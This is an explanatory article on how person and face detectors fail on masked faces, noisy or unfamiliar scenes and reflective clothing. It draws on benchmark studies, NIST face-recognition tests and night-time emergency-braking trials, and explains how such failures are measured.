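# Making person detectors robust to masks, camera noise and scene changes

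## What a person detector does and how it is scored

A person detector is a computer-vision model that takes a camera image, draws a box around each person in it and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars use such models to brake for pedestrians, robots use them to keep clear of workers, and surveillance systems use them to count people or raise an alarm. Current detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which human annotators have drawn the boxes. A detector can do well on images like the ones it learned from and still miss people who wear masks or reflective clothing, appear in noisy footage, or stand in a place unlike any in the training images. Work on robustness tries to find these failures before the detector goes into use, and to fix them. This requires some knowledge of where in its processing the detector can miss a person, and a way to count the misses.

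### From pixels to boxes

YOLO detectors are common in industry, and this section uses one version, YOLO26, as its example (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). The detector receives an image as a grid of pixels, typically 640 by 640. The first part of the network, the backbone, passes the image through many layers of small filters, which are learned in training rather than programmed by hand. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a pair of legs or the line of a head and shoulders. The backbone outputs several grids of numbers, called features, all coarser than the original image. The detector uses the finest of these grids to find small objects and the coarser ones to find large objects.

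For each of the 8,400 cells in those grids, the next part of the network (the head) outputs a candidate box and a score for each kind of object it covers. Most candidates lie on walls, road or sky and score close to zero. A person in plain view usually produces several high-scoring candidates, because neighbouring cells respond to the same body. The traditional remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next-highest box that remains. In crowds, this can delete the box of someone who stands half behind another person. YOLO26 can work this way, but by default it uses a second head that learns to give one high score per object, outputs at most 300 boxes per image and doesn't need non-maximum suppression. Jocher and colleagues report that the older method is usually slightly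 more accurate, but slower.

The last step is a threshold. The user picks a confidence value and the system drops every box that scores below it.

Other designs include Faster R-CNN, from 2015, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies and refines them. The DETR family uses the transformer architecture, known from language models, to predict a fixed-size set of boxes directly. Any of these designs can miss a person because no candidate box fits the body, or because the box that fits has too low a score. Designs that remove duplicate boxes can also lose a person at that step. Lowering the score threshold can recover only the people missed because of a low score.

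During training, many YOLO-type detectors learn about a labelled person only from grid cells whose centres fall inside that person's box. A very small person's box can be smaller than a cell and contain no centre, in which case the detector learns nothing from that example. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when picking cells, but still trains the network to predict their true size.

Person detection is related to several other tasks. Face detection finds only faces, and face recognition identifies whose face it is. Tracking links boxes from one video frame to the next to follow one person. It can bridge a frame or two in which the detector fails, but it cannot follow someone the detector never finds. The difference between detecting faces and detecting bodies matters most for what follows. In *DisguisOR* (2023), a study of ways to anonymise video from operating rooms, blacking out faces made them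 prohibitively hard for a face detector to find, while a visible nose and mouth made them easier to find. Changes to the face also reduced the performance of models that locate the joints of the whole body, but by less. A face detector's failure on a masked face is therefore weak evidence that a person detector would miss the same person.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Evaluators score a detector by measuring how closely its boxes match the annotators' boxes. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. An otherwise correct box that is shifted sideways by one third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the usual cut-off for a match.

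Matching then goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest. The first box that fits an annotated person is a true positive. A box that fits no annotated person is a false positive, or false alarm. Any further box on the same person is also a false positive, a rule that *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) states for its European street images. An annotated person without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

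Take 100 images that contain 200 people. At some threshold the detector finds 180 of them and also draws 15 false boxes. Recall, the share of people found, is 180/200, or 90 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 10 per cent. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is 180/195, or about 92 per cent, and there are 0.15 false alarms per image. Moving the threshold changes all of these at once. The first and last rows below are invented, like the middle one, but the direction of the change is general:

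| Threshold | People found | False boxes | Recall | Miss rate | Precision | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 60 | 95% | 5% | 76% | 0.60 |
| Middle | 180 | 15 | 90% | 10% | 92% | 0.15 |
| High | 150 | 3 | 75% | 25% | 98% | 0.03 |

For real detectors the effect can be much larger. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The small general-purpose version of YOLOv12 missed 5.9 per cent of them at a threshold of 0, where every guess counts, then 19.8 per cent at 0.25, 31.3 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 0.75. Over the same range Cascade R-CNN, in a version trained for pedestrians, went from 1.2 to 10.8 per cent. A confidence of 0.5 evidently means different things in different models, and a miss rate without its threshold means very little. (These figures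 also leave out the false alarms, which at a threshold of 0 would make any detector useless.)

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, so there is no need to choose one. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold falls, and higher is better. AP depends on the IoU required for a match. At an IoU of 0.5, loose boxes count as matches. The headline score on COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs, averages AP over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. It also averages over 80 kinds of object, so the 40.9 to 57.5 AP that Jocher and colleagues report for the YOLO26 family gives little information about how well these models detect people.

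Pedestrian research mostly uses the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. Evaluators set the threshold so that the detector produces a given number of false alarms per image, read off the miss rate, and do this at nine false-alarm rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. With m₁ to m₉ as the nine miss rates, the score is

exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9],

which is their geometric mean. A geometric mean leans towards the low values. Applied to just the three miss rates in the table above, it gives 10.8 per cent, where an ordinary average gives 13.3.

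Such a score makes detectors easy to rank but hides a good deal about their errors. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025, text dated 2022), Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained four detector designs eleven times each, producing 44 detectors. On the standard test, which counts people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible, the best design had an average log-average miss rate of 9.1 per cent and the worst 11.6 per cent. Most of the people in that test are far away. When Feifel and colleagues counted only clearly visible people within about 22 metres, roughly the braking distance at 30 kilometres an hour, and only false alarms unrelated to any real pedestrian, the same two designs scored 1.6 and 1.9 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The threshold needed to detect the people nearby also varied widely between runs of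 the same design, so an operator has to set it separately for each trained model. Seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one person in the foreground even at a threshold of 0.01.

An average over people can also hide failures on a small group. Suppose ten of the 200 people in the worked example wear masks and the detector misses all ten. The overall miss rate can still be 10 per cent. Only a separate count for masked people would show that their miss rate is 100 per cent.

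### Cues that happen to work

A detector can fail on one kind of person and not on another largely because of how it learns. Training software compares the network's boxes with the annotators' boxes, computes a single number for the error, and adjusts the network's millions of weights to reduce it. Nothing in this procedure defines what a person is. Any pixel pattern that helps tell people from background in the training images lowers the error, so the network comes to depend on it, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with being a person.

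In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such patterns shortcuts. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to tell drawings of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the positions changed it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the position and ignored the shape. The same can happen with photographs. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that more data alone rarely removes a shortcut, because a larger collection from the same sources tends to contain the same patterns.

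For a person detector the obvious candidates are a visible face, a clean outline and a familiar background. The evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence on how much detectors rely on the face is mixed. In the street images of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.25, hidden points on the head (eyes, ears, nose) raised the miss rate by 4.7 percentage points on average. Hidden shoulders, elbows and wrists raised it by 12.2 points, and hidden hips, knees and ankles by 21.1. The detectors also found people seen from behind more reliably than people seen from the front, which would be surprising if they needed to see a face. These are correlations (someone whose ankles are hidden is often standing behind a car that covers half the body), but they suggest that the legs matter more than the face when the whole body is in view. Results differ for close-up photographs. *Does Image Anonymization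 Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) compared models trained on ordinary images with models trained on images whose faces were blurred or blanked out. The change made no significant difference on two collections of street scenes, but it clearly lowered the AP of the boxes around people on COCO. The paper's likely explanation is that the models had learned to treat the blur itself as a sign of a human body, a shortcut the researchers had introduced by accident.

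Evidence about outlines is less direct because it comes from networks that named the object in a picture but did not have to locate it. Geirhos and colleagues collect cases in which a little noise or blur, harmless to a human viewer, completely changed a network's answer. In other cases, networks relied on surface texture and largely ignored overall shape, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. It is reasonable to guess that a detector trained on sharp daylight images depends partly on crisp edges, but this needs testing on detectors.

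*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested the effect of the background more carefully, by cutting objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them, almost unchanged, onto other scenes. It tested five detectors, including YOLO26, on these images. In images with a single object, misses rose by between 90 and 227 per cent, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell. AP fell by only 7 to 22 per cent, so AP alone would have understated the damage. On the backgrounds that fitted the object worst, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box dropped by 22.5 per cent, whereas the scores of the candidates that did form dropped by about 3 per cent. Lowering the score threshold therefore recovered only part of the loss.

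Some of the effect could come from traces left by pasting. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending the edges and got the same pattern each time. They also sorted untouched photographs by how typical the scene was for the object, and found 29 to 66 per cent more misses in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. The most typical scenes also had slightly more misses than the middle fifth, so the effect is not simply that a familiar background helps. The figures for single objects pool 30 kinds of object, including people, so the effect on people alone may be larger or smaller.

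### When the images change

A shortcut does no visible harm as long as the images in use resemble the training images. The usual test cannot reveal it either, because developers commonly split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so both contain the same regularities. The harm appears under distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on, which can be small to a human eye. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested pedestrian detectors trained on streets in and around Germany on images of streets in Los Angeles. For four of the specialised designs, the log-average miss rate was more than double that of the same design trained on the Los Angeles images. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, did about as well as if it had been trained on the Los Angeles images. Those models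 are now old, but the comparison shows that a detector can score well on images like its training images and poorly on others, and that the size of the drop depends partly on the detector's design.

A detector may miss people under some condition for three main reasons, each with a different remedy. One is that the training images did not include the condition. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests built around real distribution shifts, calls this case domain generalisation. In one of its tests, models are trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras and tested on photographs from others. The direct remedy is to add images of the missing condition. Finding out which conditions are missing means checking coverage, the extent to which the training data contain the conditions the detector will encounter.

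A condition may also be present in the training data but rare. *WILDS* calls this problem subpopulation shift, where every group appears in training but the proportions change in use. A network can reach a low average error while doing badly on a group that makes up one per cent of its examples, because that group has little effect on the average that training reduces. It helps to add examples of the rare group or give them more weight, and to judge the detector by its worst group instead of its average.

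In the remaining case, the image no longer holds enough information. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance*, shrank surveillance video until pedestrians about 200 pixels tall in the sharpest footage were about 10 pixels tall, and noted that people in degraded video may no longer be distinguishable. No training set can restore detail that the camera did not record. The remedy is a better lens, more light, a closer camera or another kind of sensor. A rough check is to show the single frame to several human annotators. If they find the person easily, the image holds enough information and the problem is the detector or its training. If they cannot, more training images are probably a waste of money, though a network may sometimes detect a faint pattern that people overlook.

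Deliberate evasion, in which someone searches for a pattern or a garment that defeats the detector, is a different problem.

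## Detection when people wear masks

In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic made masks common in public places across much of the world, but most face detectors then in use had been trained on photographs of bare faces. Over the next three years, researchers measured how well detectors handled masks, with results ranging from no visible effect to almost complete failure. Nearly all of this work concerns face detectors. What it implies for person detectors depends partly on how much of the picture a mask takes up.

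### How much of the image a mask covers

A mask covers a larger share of a detector's box when the box shows less of the body. A distant pedestrian might fill a box 60 pixels wide and 180 pixels tall. A surgical mask on that person measures about 10 by 10 pixels and covers roughly 1 per cent of the box. If the same person stands at a reception desk, where the camera sees only the head and shoulders, the box might be 200 by 200 pixels. The mask then measures perhaps 80 by 70 pixels and covers 14 per cent. A face detector draws its box around the face alone, so the share is larger still. The largest mask in the tests by the US standards institute, described below, hid around 70 per cent of the face.

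Area is only a rough guide, because a small patch can matter a great deal if the network depends on it. The distant pedestrian still has legs, arms and a complete outline, and the street results of Khoshkdahan and colleagues suggest that the legs matter more than the head. At the reception desk the legs are out of frame, so the detector has to rely on the head and shoulders. A surgical mask barely changes the outline of the head, so a detector that depends on the outline should be little affected, but one that has learned to look for eyes above a nose and mouth could be affected far more than the 14 per cent suggests.

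If this reasoning is right, masks should cause more misses as people come closer to the camera and less of the body is in view. That would reverse the usual pattern, in which distant people are the hardest to find.

### Face detectors that had not learned from masks

The simplest comparison uses the same photographs with and without masks. *Analysis of face detection, face landmarking, and face recognition performance* (Golob, 2022) tests two face detectors from dlib, a free software library, on four collections of photographs and on copies to which a program had added masks. The older detector uses hand-crafted features. It counts how many edges run in each direction in each small patch of the image, then slides a window across the image to find the pattern of counts that a face produces. The other is a neural network that learned its own features. The table gives the share of faces each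 detector found.

| Collection | Hand-crafted, no mask | Hand-crafted, mask | Neural, no mask | Neural, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELEN | 96.7% | 73.5% | 100% | 89.2% |
| LFPW | 98.7% | 80.1% | 100% | 87.8% |
| AFW | 89.6% | 56.5% | 100% | 70.8% |
| IBUG | 71.1% | 48.7% | 94.1% | 63.5% |
| Average | 89.0% | 64.7% | 98.5% | 77.8% |

The neural detector was better throughout, but masks raised its average miss rate from 1.5 to 22.2 per cent, nearly as large a rise in percentage points as the hand-crafted detector's. It had found every bare face in three of the collections, so testing it on those without masks would not have revealed this weakness. Golob did not report false alarms. The pasted masks may not all be reliable either, since programs that add masks must first find the face and sometimes put the mask in the wrong place.

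Iqbal, Shekar and Mishra (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Face Detection Algorithms for Masked Face Detection*, avoided that problem by using the annotators' boxes. They blacked out the lower half of every face in the validation images of WIDER FACE, a standard collection with Easy, Medium and Hard subsets, and ran seven neural face detectors from 2016 to 2019 on the altered images. None had been trained on such images. The best scores, read from precision-recall curves, were 84 per cent on Easy and 80 per cent on Medium, both from RetinaFace, a large detector that scores above 90 per cent on the unaltered images. The best score on Hard was 59 per cent. That subset has many small and partly hidden faces, and blacking out half of a tiny face leaves very few pixels for a detector to use.

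The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the black bar. RetinaFace scored higher on half-hidden faces than MTCNN, the oldest of the seven, did on complete ones, on all three subsets. The results don't clearly support Iqbal and colleagues' expectation that detectors that use the area around the face, such as the neck and shoulders, would have an advantage. They attribute RetinaFace's lead mainly to its large backbone, but RetinaFace lost to EXTD, a network with fewer than 100,000 adjustable weights, on the Hard subset. FaceBoxes, which they also list among the detectors that use context, came second to last. They regard their scores as a lower bound on what these designs could achieve with masked faces in the training data. The black bars were crude and could land in the wrong place when two faces were close together or a head was tilted.

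### One detector, several answers

Several groups tested MTCNN, a three-stage face detector, under different conditions. A small network scans copies of the image at several sizes and proposes windows that may contain a face. A second network discards most of them. A third makes the final decision and marks five points on the face: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth, the last three of which a mask hides.

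Cai, Ning and Belhumeur (2023), in *Masked Face Dataset Generation and Masked Face Recognition*, drew plain black, white and blue masks onto photographs of 50 people. They report that MTCNN often found no face, and that a dlib detector sometimes found one but cropped it badly. They give no detection rates. They attribute the failures to the hidden nose and mouth, which is plausible, but they did not test this. MTCNN computes its face score separately from the five facial landmarks, so a hidden mouth alone would not necessarily lower the score much.

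The same detector, MTCNN, did much better with real masks and cooperative people. For *Masked Face Recognition*, Damer, Boutros and colleagues (2021) asked 48 volunteers to film themselves at home on three days, with and without their own masks, looking into a fixed webcam. MTCNN failed in none of the comparisons between bare faces and in 4.4 per cent of those that involved a masked face, which corresponds to about 85 of the 1,920 masked frames. Because each run of ten frames came from the same short video, the failures may come from only a few people. A commercial product had no failures in either kind of comparison, but Damer and colleagues had set its quality thresholds to zero to stop it from rejecting masked faces.

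For *Deep Learning Framework to Detect Face Masks from Video Footage*, Joshi, Joshi and colleagues (2020) collected 15 videos of public places during the pandemic, each about a minute long. MTCNN found 86.4 per cent of the faces, with a precision of 94.5 per cent. The study did not compare masked faces with bare ones, and people in the videos were also far away, turned aside or in crowds, so it is unclear how many of the 13.6 per cent of faces MTCNN missed were missed because of masks. Each of these conditions probably makes the others harder to handle. *Effectiveness of Detection-based and Regression-based Approaches for Estimating Mask-Wearing Ratio* (2021) reports that older face detection methods have particular trouble with masked faces in night-time crowds and bad weather, but gives no figures.

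The same detector can miss masked faces "often" or about one time in 25, depending on the pictures, so a miss rate measured at a desk is of little use for estimating the rate in a station concourse.

### The NIST tests

The largest body of data comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from developers around the world. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms submitted before the pandemic. They drew masks of several colours, shapes and heights onto photographs of travellers at US border crossings, most of whom were looking at the camera. They recorded recognition errors and the failure-to-enrol rate, which is the share of images from which the software produced no usable description of a face. They measured this rate on 10,000 images for each kind of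 mask.

The failure-to-enrol rate only approximates the rate of missed faces, because software can also fail to enrol a face that it finds but rejects, or because it crashes. Software can also make the opposite error and enrol something that is not a face. An algorithm from the company Luxand never failed to enrol with any mask, yet it failed to recognise 99.9 per cent of people in wide light-blue masks of medium height, against 22 per cent without masks. A rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of good detection, while a high rate is more informative.

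For that same light-blue mask, enrolment failure rates ranged from zero to 93 per cent, excluding four programs that failed on every image. A Samsung S1 algorithm had the 93 per cent rate, though it had failed to recognise only 2.8 per cent of travellers without masks. NIST counts every failed enrolment as a failed recognition, so the algorithm's enrolment failure rate on bare faces cannot have been much above 2.8 per cent, and the mask must account for nearly all of the rise. Given the same kind of masked image, a Deepglint algorithm failed to enrol 1.2 per cent and correctly recognised about 98 per cent, so it had evidently located the faces. The images therefore still held enough information, and the weaker programs failed because of their design or training.

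Details of the mask made a large difference to some programs:

- **Height.** CTBC Bank's algorithm failed on 17 per cent of images when the light-blue mask sat below the nose and on 79 per cent when it covered the nose.
- **Colour.** Kneron's rate rose from 17 per cent with light-blue masks to 44 per cent with black ones, whereas Dahua's fell from 13 to 6 per cent. Ngan and colleagues could not explain why colour affected recognition accuracy.

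A test with a single type of mask could miss either effect.

Some developers improved quickly. In a second report from November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, the same NIST team added 65 newer algorithms. With the medium light-blue mask, Scanovate's failures to enrol fell from 55.3 to 1.8 per cent between versions, and Tevian's from 65.0 to 6.6. Tevian's newer version still failed on about 26 per cent of images with black masks. Vigilant Solutions stayed at 14 per cent, and one new entry failed on 83 per cent. Ngan and colleagues did not know which developers had designed their software with masks in mind, so we cannot credit the gains to training on masked images. The results do show that a high failure rate can fall sharply within months, and that newer algorithms can still fail often.

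All these results are old. Face detectors from 2025 and 2026 may well do better because they have had years of pandemic photographs to learn from, but comparable recent tests seem to be scarce. The closest current evidence is on a related task, locating the eyes, nose and mouth precisely, which *OccFace* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes as challenging when something covers part of the face. The older figures are useful evidence of how masks can cause failures, but a poor guide to how often a current product will fail.

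### What is known about whole-person detectors

The percentages above don't apply to person detectors, which can use any visible part of the body. There seem to be few, if any, published tests of person detectors on people in masks, including balaclavas and costume masks. Helmets are a partial exception because street images include many cyclists and motorcyclists, but measuring a helmet's effect would still require a test that isolates it.

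Indirect evidence suggests that masks have a small effect on detection when the whole body is visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found only a modest rise in misses when the head was hidden, even though an object that hides the head often hides more than the head. The *DisguisOR* results also suggest a small effect. There is no similar evidence for head-and-shoulders views.

Coverings that hide the whole head need separate treatment. The distant pedestrian's head, about 24 pixels high and 18 wide, takes up 4 per cent of the box, while the head in the reception-desk picture takes up about a third. A balaclava replaces skin, hair and most of the face with one uniform texture but keeps the outline. A costume mask with ears or horns also changes the outline, removing the cue that a surgical mask leaves intact. These are reasons to test such coverings, but they are not enough to predict miss rates.

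Person detectors have serious trouble when much of the body is hidden. Hasan and colleagues tested Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons, a collection of street images from Germany and nearby countries. The detector's log-average miss rate was 11.2 per cent for mostly visible people and 37.1 per cent for heavily hidden people. Part of that gap probably comes from crowds, where non-maximum suppression can delete overlapping boxes.

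A surgical mask covers only about 1 per cent of a pedestrian's bounding box, so a pedestrian who puts one on stays in the mostly visible group. People in the heavily hidden group have more than a third of the body hidden, so the 37.1 per cent figure does not estimate the effect of masks. It does suggest that masks could matter for people already half hidden behind a counter or a parked car, because few cues remain and the face may be one of them. A benchmark that groups people only by how much of the body is visible cannot reveal such an effect, because it puts masked and bare-faced people in the same group.

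### A paired test

An operator can test how masks affect a particular detector by photographing each person with and without a mask, in the same place, pose, clothing and light, and from the same distance. The operator varies which picture comes first, so that a change in daylight does not always affect the masked one, then runs the detector at the confidence threshold it will have in use and compares the results pair by pair.

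Suppose 200 pairs give these invented results:

| | Found without mask | Missed without mask |
|---|---|---|
| **Found with mask** | 180 | 2 |
| **Missed with mask** | 12 | 6 |

The detector missed the person in 8 of 200 pictures (4 per cent) without masks and 18 of 200 (9 per cent) with them. The difference comes entirely from the 14 of the 200 pairs in which the result changed. The detector missed only the masked person in 12 of these pairs and only the unmasked person in 2. If masks had no effect, each of the 14 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time (McNemar's test). Comparing masked people with different, unmasked people would require many more pictures to reach the same confidence, because differences in height, clothing and position would add variation to the results.

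The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If 12 of the misses come from repeated photographs of three people, the evidence is much weaker than it looks, so photographing more people is better than taking more pictures of each. The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect the operator needs to detect.

Ngan and colleagues note that a dark mask can make an automatic camera brighten the picture until the area around the eyes is overexposed, and that a white mask can make it darken the picture until that area is underexposed. Because this also happens in use, the main test should leave automatic exposure on. A second test with fixed exposure can show whether a drop in detection comes from the camera's adjustment or from the mask itself.

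Drawing masks onto existing photographs produces perfectly matched pairs at almost no cost, but it leaves out shadows and the camera's reaction. For detection the difference may be modest. In the webcam study by Damer and colleagues, MTCNN failed in 5.1 per cent of comparisons with drawn masks and 4.4 per cent with real ones. That is one face detector and 48 people, so drawn masks are better for a first search for problems than for the final figure. (Pasting masks onto training images is a separate use of the same technique.)

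The confidence scores are also worth keeping. If a person's score drops from 0.9 to 0.55 when the mask goes on and the threshold is 0.5, the detector finds the person in both pictures, but a little noise or distance could cause a miss. For people the detector does miss, rerunning it with a very low threshold shows whether the mask lowered the score of a well-placed box or left no such box. The test should include at least one full-body view and one in which a desk, a doorway or the edge of the image cuts off everything below the shoulders, because the mask's predicted effect, based on the geometry, is larger in the cut-off view.

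## Reflective clothing and unusual appearance

Reflective clothing changes much more of a person's appearance than a mask does, and several organisations have measured its effect on systems that detect whole people. Between January 2025 and October 2026, three of them published track tests of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect a pedestrian in its path. In each test, at least one car responded to a dummy in ordinary clothes but not to one in clothing meant to make people easier to see.

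Reflective clothing uses retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source and so shines brightly at night to a driver sitting just above the headlights. Workwear usually combines bands of this material with fluorescent fabric, which stands out mainly by day. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, note that nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. They also cite earlier research in which emergency braking cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but brought no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Reflective clothing is therefore most useful to pedestrians in the dark, when the braking systems are weakest.

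### Three tests at night

Kidd and Spivey ran their test for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road from the near side or the far side. The dummy wore all black, black with a reflective running jacket, black with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. Lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level US federal guidance recommends. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much, on average, cars using low-beam headlights slowed before reaching the dummy. A figure of 100 per cent would mean that the car stopped in time in every run.

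| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run except one, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of light. The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent.

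Without street lighting, the Honda on low beams did not slow for any outfit, so those runs show only that it failed in the dark. Clothing made a difference once there was some light, when the Honda slowed for black clothing and for white clothing but never for either reflective outfit. The Mazda responded better to the reflective jacket than to black clothing in poor light, but worse at 20 lux. With the reflective strips, it did not react at all.

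Each figure in the table averages at most six runs, because Kidd and Spivey made up to three in each direction and ended a series early once the result was clear. Some odd results may well be due to chance, for example the Honda's better performance for white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. The zeros for the strips are harder to attribute to chance, because they occurred at all three lighting levels in two different cars.

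Real safety clothing has reflective strips on bright fabric, unlike the artificial outfit with strips on black cloth. The American Automobile Association tested such clothing for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a dummy that crossed in front of four cars travelling at 40 km/h. The dummy first wore standard non-reflective clothes, then a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands, which meet the US Class 3 standard for roadside workers. There was no street lighting, and the cars used their low beams. The table shows results for five night-time runs per car and outfit.

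| Car | Braked, standard clothes | Avoided impact, standard clothes | Braked, workwear | Avoided impact, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With standard clothes, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, AAA tested earlier versions of the same four models in the same scenario at night, and none of them even gave a warning in 16 runs, so the technology has clearly improved. With workwear, the cars avoided the dummy in 13 of 20 runs, a slight improvement on average, but one car drove into it at full speed five times in a row.

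Five runs is a small sample, though. If clothing made no difference to the Accord and its three responses fell at random among the ten runs, all three would land in the standard-clothes half one time in twelve. The evidence for the Malibu's apparent improvement is weaker still, because it avoided only four impacts in total and a split at least this favourable to workwear would occur by chance about 26 per cent of the time. The CR-V's result makes the Accord's more convincing, since both cars are Hondas and neither responded to any reflective outfit at night.

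The German motoring club ADAC tested emergency braking in six current cars and published the results in a press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). The cars were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, all six braked in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest, but nearly all braked too late or not at all when it wore standardised reflective workwear. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran into the road from behind a parked car.

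ADAC modelled its runs on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but set a separate reference speed for each car, so the results don't rank the cars against each other. They show how each car's behaviour changed with the clothing, which matters more here, and that the problem persisted in late 2026.

### Braking is not the same as detecting

All three tests measured whole cars. Between the camera and the brakes there is a person detector, usually some tracking, often a radar, and a program that decides whether braking is justified. A failure at any of these stages can cause a collision.

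AAA's daytime runs with the Tesla show that collisions can be a misleading measure of detection. With the dummy in standard clothes, the car gave a warning in all five runs, at a distance of about 24 to 27 metres, so it had evidently detected something in its path. Its automatic brakes never came on, however. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, as the procedure required, and only the electric motor slowed the car. This was just enough to avoid a collision in three runs, but in the other two the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. A score based on collisions would count those two runs as missed pedestrians.

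The Malibu's night runs show a similar gap. The car warned earlier with workwear, at an average of 14.3 metres compared with 10.8 metres in the four standard-clothes runs that produced a warning, but it did not brake earlier. The two runs with the earliest warnings, at 15.8 and 18.1 metres, had the latest braking, at 6.5 and 6.1 metres, and both ended in an impact. A car braking at 1 g, about the most a dry road allows, needs 6.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so braking this late left little or no margin. The workwear may have made the dummy easier to detect without making the software brake sooner.

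A run with no warning and no braking is better evidence of a detection failure, and this happened in all five of the Accord's runs with workwear. Even in those runs, the detector may have drawn a box around the dummy but given it a score too low for the rest of the system to use.

### Why reflective clothing might cause misses

One explanation is that the strips break up the outline of the body. Under low beams, black cloth reflects so little light that it blends into the road behind it, so the camera records separate bright bars with no visible body between them. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as a segmented form instead of a complete human one. Human drivers can recognise a pedestrian from the same pattern because the bars swing the way a walking person's joints do, and people recognise that movement quickly. A detector that processes each frame separately,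 like the YOLO detectors described earlier, cannot use that movement.

The Mazda's results fit this account. The jacket, a single connected shape, made the car brake harder in poor light, and the strips made it stop reacting. ADAC's results roughly fit too. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026) reports that it was reflectors placed low on the body that disturbed the systems, which would explain why a vest was harmless. In the street images of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did, so bright bands across the legs could plausibly do more damage than bands across the chest. AAA's workwear, however, included reflective trousers, and three of the four cars coped with it. Kidd and Spivey had suggested that bright fabric behind the strips might keep the body visible as a whole, but the Accord's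 failure shows that this doesn't always work.

Exposure problems could also explain the results. A strong reflection can overwhelm the pixels that record it and spill into their neighbours, or make the camera shorten its exposure until everything else goes dark. The Mazda's results count against this explanation, because the jacket has far more reflective surface than the strips but impaired the car's response less. Exposure remains a possible cause for the Honda CR-V, which did not respond to either outfit. Brightness alone does not explain the Honda's results, because it slowed most for white clothing.

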